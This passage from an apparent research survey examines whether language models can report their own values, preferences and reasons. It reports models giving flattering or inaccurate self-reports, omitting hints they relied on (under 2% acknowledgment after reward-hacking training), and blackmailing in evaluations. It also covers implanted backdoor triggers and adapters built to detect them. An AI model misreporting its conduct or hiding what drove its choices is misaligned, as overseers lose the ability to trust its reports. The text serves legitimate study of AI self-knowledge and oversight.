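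When Llama saw the exact test questions and predicted its response to each, its score rose to +0.20. Blandfort and Pawar predicted Llama's behavior better without asking it anything, by averaging the rates at which the other models gave in on each subject. This average correlated with Llama's behavior at +0.37.

A low score means little if a model's behavior isn't distinctive, because then it has nothing about itself to know. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the measurable variation in a model's behavior other models don't share:

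1 − (*r*/*c*)²

*r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models find mostly the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. The models therefore had a lot to know about themselves when it came to rule-breaking, but they scored only +0.11 even when they saw how each conversation began. That score rests on just seven conditions per model.

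### Taking the self out of the question

The most informative comparisons change only whom the question is about. These are the average scores across models and evaluations.

| What the models saw | Asked about themselves | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

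With the exact questions, models' answers about AI agents in general predicted their own behavior about as well as their answers about themselves did. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error.

The +0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging many models' answers cancels out some of the individual errors that remain in a single model's answer. In a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against every model's behavior. The answers correlated with the model's own behavior at +0.27 and with other models' behavior at +0.25, a difference of only 0.02.

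The descriptions of the situations said "you", which might have led a model to simulate itself even when the question was about agents in general. To rule this out, the researchers rewrote the descriptions in the third person. The scores for the two questions were then almost identical.

Models improved to +0.19 when they saw their own measured behavior in other conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached +0.28. Models were no better at using their own record than another model's. These results support the idea that a model can learn about its values by studying its record, but they also suggest that the company could give the record to someone else and do at least as well.

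A model's answers about the exact questions added a little (+0.12) to what the other models' behavior already predicted, mostly for demographic bias and for giving in to users. This is the one possible trace of self-knowledge, but a model could add this much just by reading the questions carefully.

The scoring also gives no credit for knowing the overall level of a behavior, which a specification would need. A model that knew it was unusually sycophantic, but not in which subjects, would score zero. But the overall levels that models predicted don't suggest much self-knowledge. In one analysis, models underestimated their own rates for forbidden tools by 0.32 on average, and the average of other models' self-reports was too low by the same amount.

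### A shift towards the flattering answer

One clear effect of asking about "you" was that models made more flattering predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact questions, the difference was 0.09. On exam accuracy, where a high number is flattering, models gave higher numbers for themselves, so they weren't simply lowering every prediction.

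The individual answers suggest why. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% for otherwise identical questions about a typical assistant. A model tended to answer questions about itself with a policy, such as "I would not", but the same model might reason that typical assistants give a lot of weight to a confident user, and predict that they would always give in.

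The model's answer may accurately describe what it endorses, as a flatterer's "I don't flatter" may. But the researchers had asked in how many of 100 such situations the model would act that way, so anyone who takes the answer at face value will be misled, and a successor trained on it would learn what the model endorses rather than how it acts.

Models denied a behavior more strongly when the question made it sound worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted that it would pick the wrong answer for extra points 75% of the time. When the question spelled out that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to zero. In the blackmail evaluation, models read the whole scenario and still predicted rates close to 0%. Actual rates reached 85% in one scenario that tests whether a model would let someone die.

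The researchers also tried asking in slang while assuring the models that models do this all the time. Llama 4 Maverick then gave informative answers about forbidden tools, but the other models kept denying everything or gave answers that were mostly noise.

The 0.15 is the difference between what models predict for themselves and what they predict for other agents, and the lower prediction is sometimes the more accurate one. With only a description, models underestimated by just 0.02 how often they would choose wrong answers for points, while their predictions for agents in general were 0.31 too high. For forbidden tools, their predictions were 0.42 too low for themselves and 0.35 too low for agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so they present it as descriptive rather than as a test of a prediction.

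### Larger models

On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, the frontier models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, though the 95% confidence interval (−0.12 to +0.17) leaves room for a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give more accurate self-reports (a correlation of +0.48), but with so few models this could easily be chance. When reasoning or greater capability improved models' predictions of their own behavior, it also improved their predictions of other models' behavior.

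Ruthenis expected self-knowledge to become easy for a strongly superintelligent agent. These results show no early sign of that trend, but they cover a narrow range of models, none of which is still at the frontier.

The comparison covers only four evaluations, partly because the frontier models often behaved too well. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed anyone or did anything similar, so there was no variation to predict. Blandfort and Pawar can't tell whether these models are safe or recognized the tests. They acknowledge that they used only public evaluations and low reasoning settings, and that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. Before scoring the final test, they wrote down 13 expectations. Nine held, including the central one that removing the self would not make the predictions less accurate, and one held partially.

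### Training a model on its own record

If models lack this knowledge, a developer could try to teach it to them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, each on its own measured behavior. A typical training example showed the model several questions of one kind and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with yes. The correct response was the model's measured rate, such as 83 out of 100.

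All four models became better at predicting their own answers to new kinds of questions, but the training also changed how they answered. The researchers call this the *fixed-point problem*. In a hypothetical example, a model answers yes to 80% of certain questions, but after it is trained to report 80%, it answers yes to 60%. If the developer instead trains the original model to report 60%, the resulting model answers yes to 55%.

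If *F*(*r*) is the rate a model ends up with after learning to report *r*, its report is correct only where

*F*(*r*) = *r*.

In this example, *F*(*r*) = 40 + *r*/4, so the value would settle at about 53% over further rounds. With a steeper *F*, each round could overshoot by more than the last, and the value would never settle. The researchers ran only one round.

After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behavior (0.95) than with its new behavior (0.85), so it was partly describing the model it used to be. Gemma-4-31B changed little, and its two correlations were almost equal. According to the labels in the paper's table, Llama's predictions fit its new behavior (0.93) better than its old behavior (0.74), although the paper's text gives Llama as the main example of a model describing its former self.

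The training also taught the models very little about their behavior elsewhere. When the researchers instead trained Llama to predict features of single responses, as Binder and colleagues had done, its accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its score for predicting how often it would show a behavior across situations rose only from +0.18 to +0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis about this difference. A *forward pass* is one run of the network, from the text it has read to its prediction of the next word. When a model is about to give a certain answer, information about that answer is already in the forward pass, and training only has to teach the model to report it. But no single forward pass represents how often the model gives in across a hundred conversations, because that depends on how the weights respond to each conversation. Training can then only make the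 model memorize a number for a given kind of question, which would explain why the skill doesn't carry over to other kinds.

The condo experiments may fit this hypothesis, even though a taste in condos is also a tendency across many choices and a model that had learned Macbeth's could report it to some extent. The model has to use the importance of ceiling height every time it chooses a condo as Macbeth, so something like that number may be present in each forward pass, whereas it never has to use its own rate of giving in. If the hypothesis is right, models should be better at reporting what they weigh in a decision than how often they do something. A specification could then include the considerations the model reports, and someone else could measure the rates.

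The researchers suggest testing the hypothesis by training a probe to predict the model's rates from its network's activity. If the probe succeeded, the model would have the information but be failing to put it into words.

### Stated values and actual choices

Other researchers have asked whether models act on the values they state, but not whether those statements are specific to one model. They borrow the distinction in economics between *stated preferences* (what people say they prefer) and *revealed preferences* (what their choices imply).

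Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then gave them specific situations to decide. If *P*(*A*) is the probability that a model favors principle *A* in general, and *P*(*A* | context) the probability that it follows *A* in the situations, the deviation is

*D* = |*P*(*A* | context) − *P*(*A*)|.

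The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions, although it made choices in the specific situations.

Some of these deviations may not be inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 approved of sacrificing one life to save five and would swerve a car into one person to spare five others, but not into two. The researchers count this as a deviation, though they had never asked it about sacrificing two. Another general question was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, and the matching situations began by telling the model that it was Peter or Kate. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to this kind of role-play, and to calling it gender bias when a model has to choose a pronoun for a nurse.

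The measured gap also depends heavily on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They ranked the values separately from each set of answers and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its value rankings from abstract comparisons and from dilemmas was about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because that ranking now reflected only its clear preferences. When models could avoid choosing in the dilemmas as well, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. A model's apparent knowledge of its own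 priorities can therefore depend heavily on whether it may decline to choose.

A company that asks a model to rank its values should probably let it answer "it depends". The ranking will be more accurate but will settle fewer conflicts, since models gave neutral answers in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking into its instructions and gave it the dilemmas again. This did not reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and it made the match worse in the Claude models. A model evidently doesn't follow a list of values just because the list is its own, though training on a ranking may work better than an instruction.

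### Naming what mattered in a decision

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), four small models, each with and without reasoning, chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and the model had to name the one that mattered most to each choice. The researchers estimated a weight for each attribute from 400 practice problems per topic, much as in the condo experiments. An attribute's influence on a particular choice is its weight times the difference between the two options' ratings. For example, if safety has a weight of 1.5 and efficacy a weight of 2, and one drug is two levels safer and one level more effective, then safety contributes 3 and efficacy 2. Safety mattered most to that choice, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

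The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the models named the most influential attribute only 61.0% of the time. They named a different attribute 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest in influence, compared with 11% in the quarter where the top two were furthest apart.

Some of the mismatches mattered, though. Freedman and Toni took 314 of them and removed one attribute at a time from the problem. Removing the attribute with the most influence according to the weights changed the model's choice 59% of the time, while removing the one the model had named changed it 36% of the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label, but they often failed to name the one that mattered most.

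### When stated preferences predict behavior

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a much closer match. They asked five frontier models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred, and in separate conversations asked which ones a user should donate to. The rank correlation between preferences and advice was between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

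The match mostly disappeared when the models had to do work. In one experiment, they answered reading questions for a user who would donate the prize money to a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they liked the recipient, but by less than one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear effect. On harder tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, although they could have missed a small one. Perhaps training to be helpful overrides such preferences, in which case a model could sincerely prefer one charity and still work equally hard for another.

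"Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, so the strong correlations mostly show that models answer consistently. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models' answers against less similar choices. It estimates preferences from the answers and uses those estimates to predict what models do in the last round of economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

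Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave eleven models questionnaires and then tested the models' behavior, varying both the kind of question and the setting. Answers about broad personality traits, such as whether the model is cautious, predicted almost nothing. Answers about a specific intention, such as flipping cards carefully in the coming card game, predicted behavior much better. In tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, their average correlation with behavior was 0.40, which is within the usual range for people.

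But in that comparison the model could still see its questionnaire answers while it took the test. When the questionnaire and the test were in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy. The models' sycophancy was also inconsistent from one conversation to the next, so the questionnaire had no stable tendency to measure.

Implicit bias was much more stable, but the self-reports predicted it in the wrong direction. When both parts were in one conversation, a model gave *more* stereotyped answers in the runs where it had stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, with a correlation of −0.59.

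### Where the results fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how closely the question resembles the behavior and whether the earlier answer is still in the model's context. The donation advice resembled the preference question, and Kocielnik and colleagues got their best results within one conversation. Neither condition holds for a successor, because a specification has to cover situations that don't resemble the request to write it.

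Many of the results also don't conflict, because the researchers measured different things. Slama and colleagues could be right that a model's preferences predict its advice even if another model's preferences would predict it equally well. Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier studies of stated preferences didn't make this comparison. The deviations that Gu and colleagues measured don't show that models lack self-knowledge, because the researchers asked the models for their principles and never asked them to predict their own choices. Someone can believe in sharing equally, know that they will take the bigger slice, and say so if asked.

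The findings on capability are harder to reconcile. Mahajan and colleagues found that stated and revealed rankings agreed better in more capable models when models could decline to choose in the abstract comparisons. The rank correlation between capability and agreement was 0.58 across 16 models. Blandfort and Pawar found no clear gain with capability. More capable models may know themselves better in ways that predicting rates doesn't capture, or they may just be better at stating the values that all AI assistants share and at acting on them. Researchers could check by using one model's stated ranking to predict another model's choices in the dilemmas. If it predicted those choices as well as the second model's own ranking did, the improvement would not be in self-knowledge.

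## Confabulated explanations of one's own choices

A model that can't report how often it does something can usually still give a reason for doing it. Suppose an employer asks a model to choose between two job applicants who are about equally good, and it picks Anna because her application comes first. It would have picked Ben if his had come first. Some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested similarly showed a strong preference for the first option they saw. When the employer asks for a reason, the model answers that Anna has more experience managing people.

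The model is confabulating if it doesn't know that the order mattered and mentions experience because it is a sensible thing to hire for, but lying if it knows and mentions experience to hide this. If it didn't know, saying "I don't know" would have been more useful to the employer. The model could also be right by accident, if Anna's experience really did decide the matter but the model would have cited it anyway as the generic explanation for a hiring decision. Similarly, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model only because its developers trained it to.

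Suppose an AI system compares two job applications, recommends Anna, and cites her experience to the employer. It could give the same explanation whether it was confabulating, lying or guessing correctly. Swapping the order of the applications would show whether order affected the choice. Whether the real cause of the choice also produced the explanation is a separate question, and psychologists have been testing this kind of causal dependence in people for decades.

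### How people explain their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a survey in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to see everything before they decide. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

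They also describe an older experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie them together. Once people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Most said the idea had just come to them, and a psychology professor reported images of monkeys swinging from trees. When Maier pressed them, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier had also given some people a useless hint first, twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not. So even the people who named the right cause may only have been picking the one that seemed most likely.

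Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it, but in three of the fifteen rounds he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

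People noticed only 13% of the switches at once, and at most 26% including those they mentioned afterwards. Using faces that looked less alike made no difference. The explanations for switched faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces people had actually chosen. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde. Others described the face originally chosen, as when someone said that a solemn-looking woman had smiled. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, people may confabulate most of their ordinary explanations too. But attractiveness may be a special case, since people often like a face without having reasons they could remember.

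In split-brain patients, researchers can be certain that the part of the brain giving the explanation never had the relevant information. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken claw on the side of the visual field that reaches the speaking left half, and a snowy scene on the side that reaches the right half, which controls the left hand. The patient's left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel. When they asked why, the patient said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

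*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that people who confabulate after brain damage sincerely believe what they say, so they aren't lying. It is less clear what belief would mean for a language model, but a model that represents the real cause of its choice and conceals it still differs in practice from one that doesn't represent the cause at all.

Jack Lindsey ran a rough counterpart to the switched photographs test on Claude Opus 4.1. He inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's answers, where it made no sense, and in its next turn the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the network's activity just before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. The model therefore seems to draw on its earlier activity to some extent, rather than just defending whatever is in the text. This test was easier than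 the photograph test, though, because "bread" was clearly out of place, while either face was a reasonable choice.

### When people's explanations are right

People's explanations are often correct. If a stranger hits you and walks away, you will dislike him and know why. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate explanations when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and few other causes seem plausible. They expect people to miss the effects of order and context, and of things that didn't happen. For example, if a colleague never says hello, someone may sense that the colleague dislikes them, but cite a remark the colleague once made as the reason.

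The researchers also tested whether accurate explanations come from looking inward. People read a file about a woman who would be working with clients and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied up to five facts about her and compared the ratings to measure each fact's true effect. They then asked the readers how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Outsiders who had never seen the file estimated the same influences from a short description.

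| Judgment | Correlation of readers' explanations with the true effects | Correlation of readers' explanations with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Her intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Her sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Her flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about intelligence, but the outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). Everyone knows which facts are supposed to make a person seem intelligent, and in this case the common assumption happened to be true. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct explanation is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. Researchers now apply this standard of privileged access to models.

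Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists also had some success describing how they weighed different factors. Their descriptions at least partly matched the weights researchers recovered from their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson reply that these professionals had learned the weights as rules. To show that the descriptions reflected more than learned rules, researchers would have to ask a stockbroker about another stockbroker's weights and check whether those answers predicted the first stockbroker's decisions as well as the self-description did. Blandfort and Pawar ran much the same check on models, with discouraging results.

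Critics have objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalyzed the experiment with the file and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. Another weakness is that Nisbett and Wilson mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they say their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the subjects' explanations.

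A more recent reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that skeptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is about. A shopper who says that the last pair felt softer may be correctly reporting how it felt, even though its position made it feel that way. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people have direct access to a "great storehouse of private knowledge." Introspection could therefore be fairly reliable about what someone felt or wanted but much less reliable about what caused it, which is a problem for a specification because it needs to include some of those causes.

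Freedman and Toni found a result for models similar to the one for the outsiders. In new conversations, they had the same models score how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. These scores identified the most influential attribute 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the models had named it when they chose. Having just made the decision evidently gave a model no advantage in explaining it. The model may have inferred its explanation from the problem, as an outsider would.

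### Reasoning that leaves out a planted hint

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not show how they reached their decisions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this doubt to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 planted biases in prompts, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an expert. The biases changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

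Later studies measured how often this happens. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favors a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they count the hint as having influenced it and check whether the reasoning acknowledges this:

acknowledgment rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers).

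In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning rewarded models for exploiting the hints, they did so more and more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This last figure is the most worrying for a specification, because it concerns a disposition that training had just strengthened.

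Young ran a similar test on twelve open models with 498 questions. The average rate was 69.7%, but it varied a lot with the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledgment rate |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
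| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

Models' written reasoning mentioned hints that involved cheating more readily than it mentioned the influence of agreeing with an expert or with themselves. This may be because models have learned to comment on cheating, while agreeing with a professor looks like ordinary good sense. If so, written reasoning will be least informative about the respectable-looking habits that a model is most likely to pass on.

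The figure for the professor also depends on what counts as acknowledgment. For the table, another model judged whether the reasoning admitted relying on the hint. A looser method, which mostly looked for any mention of the professor, gave a rate of 97.3%. Apparently, models often note what the professor thinks, then argue their way to the same answer as though they had reached it independently. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar process inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a hard calculation and a suggested answer, the model worked backwards from the suggestion and produced intermediate steps that would lead to it.

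Newer models acknowledged hints somewhat more often in Young's test. The rate was 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, compared with 74.8% for the older DeepSeek-R1, and 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 56.3% for QwQ-32B. But R1's rate in the earlier study was 39%, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. That difference between studies is larger than the difference between generations, so the improvement is hard to interpret. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

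Reasoning also seems to help models name their reasons. In all three subjects in Freedman and Toni's experiments, three of the four model families named the right attribute more often with reasoning than without, while the fourth named it less often.

A model may acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. In a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in its answers. It would be wrong to call such an answer a confabulation, because the model had acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. The omission isn't necessarily a lie either, because the prompt told the model to select an answer and never asked what had influenced it. A company that wants to know a model's reasons is better off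 checking its reasoning than its answer, if the company can see the reasoning.

A self-critical tone doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six frontier models guessed which answer a teenager had written, learned the truth and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, mentioning stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. Yet in separate sessions it made the least accurate guesses of the six and stated the highest confidence in them. Self-criticism in one session can't improve guesses in another, but readers might easily mistake it for self-knowledge.

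### Doing a sum one way and explaining it another

Models can also misdescribe how they do something when no bias is involved. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and traced how the network arrived at 95. One path estimated the total at around 92, while a parallel path worked out that the last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

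Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to calculate internally without such guidance, and training kept whatever methods worked. The tracing method captures only part of what the network computes, even on short prompts, so the model may also use other paths to add the numbers. Still, nothing in the trace resembled carrying the 1.

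A model's explanation of its values could easily differ from its behavior in the same way. The model learned to explain tact by reading a great deal about why people should be tactful, but it learned when to soften its criticism from raters' scores. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the behavior.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would make sense of the answer if true, rather than a description of mechanisms, and that people don't report the activity of their neurons either. This seems right for the sum, since carrying the 1 justifies the answer 95 and a pupil who reads that explanation will learn to add. But someone who wants to know which sums the model will get wrong needs to know how it actually adds. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026)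 similarly distinguishes producing a plausible rationale, which models do well, from identifying the source of a decision.

### Two reasons that fit the same record

The explanations in a specification have to make sense to the people who approve it, and they have to lead the successor to act as the old model would in situations the document doesn't mention. A list of verdicts isn't enough, because the successor would have to guess what they have in common. The successor can apply the old model's stated reasons to new cases, but it will apply a confabulated reason as readily as a real one.

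The model in the opening example checks for other copies before it deletes a file. Suppose it deletes the file if there is a copy, and otherwise sometimes stops to ask the user. Its record might look like this.

| File | Is there another copy? | Would the owner want it back? | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's invoices | Yes | Yes | Deleted it |
| An old installer | Yes | No | Deleted it |
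| A draft of a thesis | No | Yes | Stopped and asked |
| Wedding photographs | No | Yes | Stopped and asked |

Asked for its reason, the model might equally say that nothing irreplaceable should be lost or that people shouldn't lose things they would want back. Under the first reason, it should stop whenever no other copy of a file exists. Under the second, it should stop only when no other copy exists and the owner would want the file back. Both reasons fit the record perfectly because every file in it that had no other copy was one the owner would want back.

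Suppose a woman asks the successor to delete the only copy of some letters from her abusive ex-husband. She knows it is the only copy and has wanted to be rid of the letters for years. A successor that learned the first reason will stop and may urge her to keep an archive, while one that learned the second will delete the letters.

Real records leave many more cases open than this example does. Two yes-or-no facts allow only four kinds of case, and the record covers three of them. Ten such facts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a record covers 900 of these, either choice is possible in each of the other 124, so 2¹²⁴ different rules fit everything the model has ever done. Nearly all of these rules are too strange for anyone to propose, but several are likely to sound sensible. The model will tend to offer whichever sounds best, and if that rule is wrong, rereading the record will not show it.

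The company could give the old model the request about the letters and see what it does, much as Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time to see which mattered. This works well for distinguishing between any two reasons that someone has already thought of, but it is hard to think of the second reason when the first is plausible and fits everything so far.

Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being cold and rigid. Most who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The second group said the accent had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made them dislike the accent. If these students had written a specification for judging teachers, it would have marked people down for having an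 accent. A successor following it would have penalized a warm teacher for his accent, even though the same students would have liked both him and the accent.

### Reasons that become true

A confabulated reason can become true. A man stops eating meat because his girlfriend is a vegetarian, but tells everyone he does it for the animals. After a few years of saying this, he may keep avoiding meat even if she leaves him. Similarly, a model that says it checks for copies because nothing irreplaceable should be lost might start to act on that principle. *Value Formation* gives another example, in which a person concludes "I like spiders" and then suppresses a fear of them.

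Some evidence suggests that giving a reason can change what a model does. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that when models had to write a rationale before answering questions about affordable housing, between a fifth and more than a third of the choices of interest changed. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices between risky options closer to those of a textbook rational agent. Their choices were often less rational when they were asked for a full mathematical explanation instead.

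These results support only part of the objection. The choices changed while the model was writing its reasons, and nothing indicates that the reasons influenced later conversations. The models also didn't simply start following the reasons they gave, since the housing choices moved in different directions in different models. Mahajan and colleagues also found that putting a model's own ranking of values into its instructions didn't reliably make the model follow it.

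Training is a stronger influence than an instruction, so the objection is more convincing for a successor. If a company trains the successor on the first reason, the successor may keep the letters because it objects to losing anything irreplaceable, and its explanation would then be true. But if the old model would have deleted the letters, the specification has given the successor a new value instead of passing on an old one. The company might prefer the new value, but it should at least compare the two reasons before training on one of them, so that it doesn't adopt a value only because it was the easiest thing for the old model to say.

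## Reading one's values from the weights

Whatever would make the old model delete the letters or keep them is somewhere in its weights. An AI system could examine a copy of its weights, as people can't do with their own brains, and write its specification from what it finds. Ideally, it would discover habits that it never mentions when asked.

### Why weights are not a readable record

The weights file contains billions of numbers and no sentence about deleting things. Each number affects behavior only when the network multiplies it by other numbers that represent some text, so the easiest way to learn a model's values from its weights is to run the model and see what it does.

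Even a small adapter, like those in the gambling experiments, is hard to read. Doubling every number in its matrix *B* and halving every number in *A* leaves their product unchanged, so two files with different numbers can produce the same behavior. *W2T* (2026) treats this as a core obstacle and converts equivalent adapters to one standard form before reading them. Specially trained language models can work out what very small networks compute, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) mentions some that reach 99% accuracy with the help of outside code. However, calculating a network's output falls far short of identifying what the network values.

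*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to writing a specification from weights. The researchers studied adapters that replace instruction documents, such as a guide to reviewing code, and tried to reconstruct each document from its adapter's weights. A program using only those weights picked the right document out of 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters. But a model trained to write the document from the weights drew only about one bit of information from them, as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

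Running the adapter worked much better. The researchers attached it to its network, along with a second adapter trained to make the network write out the document. This recovered 39% to 44% of the key instructions in documents not used to train the second adapter, and under 2% when they attached the wrong adapter.

Those adapters came from a program that had learned to store the text of documents. Swadha and colleagues also made adapters for 41 other skills by training only on answers that a document had shaped, not on the document itself. The same method recovered between 1% and 2% of the instructions from these adapters. Yet the adapters did carry the skills, because attaching them improved the model about half as much as the original document did.

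Most learned values resemble this second kind of adapter, since training rewards a model for its answers and not for reciting its reasons. If a company also trained the model on a document about how it should behave, the model might recite the document very well, but this would reveal what the company wrote, which may not be how the model acts.

### Training a model to describe how it changed

If a network can't describe its dispositions, researchers can train an adapter that makes it do so. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls its version *Diff Interpretation Tuning*. The "diff" is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning.

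Researchers made 4,760 altered versions of a model, each trained to bring up a particular topic only after a secret trigger. One version worked basketball into its answers if the message began with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of the versions so that each, with the adapter attached, would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?"

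On the other 100 versions, a judge gave the answers of the small model Qwen3-4B an average of 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. An outside model that read the altered model's replies to twenty ordinary questions scored 1.38, because the questions didn't contain the trigger and the favorite topic rarely came up. The adapter could therefore reveal a disposition that was inactive at the time, which neither the model's unaided answers nor a small sample of its behavior would show.

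Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the trigger that activates a disposition instead of the topic, and in all five models they tested, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right. They suggest that finding a trigger may be harder in principle. Someone who reads the code of a password check can see that it sometimes outputs "yes" without being able to work out the password. This is a serious gap for a specification, because "I soften my criticism" is of little use to a successor that doesn't know for whom.

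The skill was also narrow. An adapter trained to name favorite topics scored 1.25 at summarizing news that other versions of the model had learned, while an adapter trained on news scored 4.22.

### One adapter for many kinds of behavior

Shenoy and colleagues wanted a more general approach, so they trained one *introspection adapter* to work with nearly 700 altered models across eight categories. The implanted behaviors included the backdoors and quirks mentioned earlier, as well as always recommending the cheapest home and playing down fire risks.

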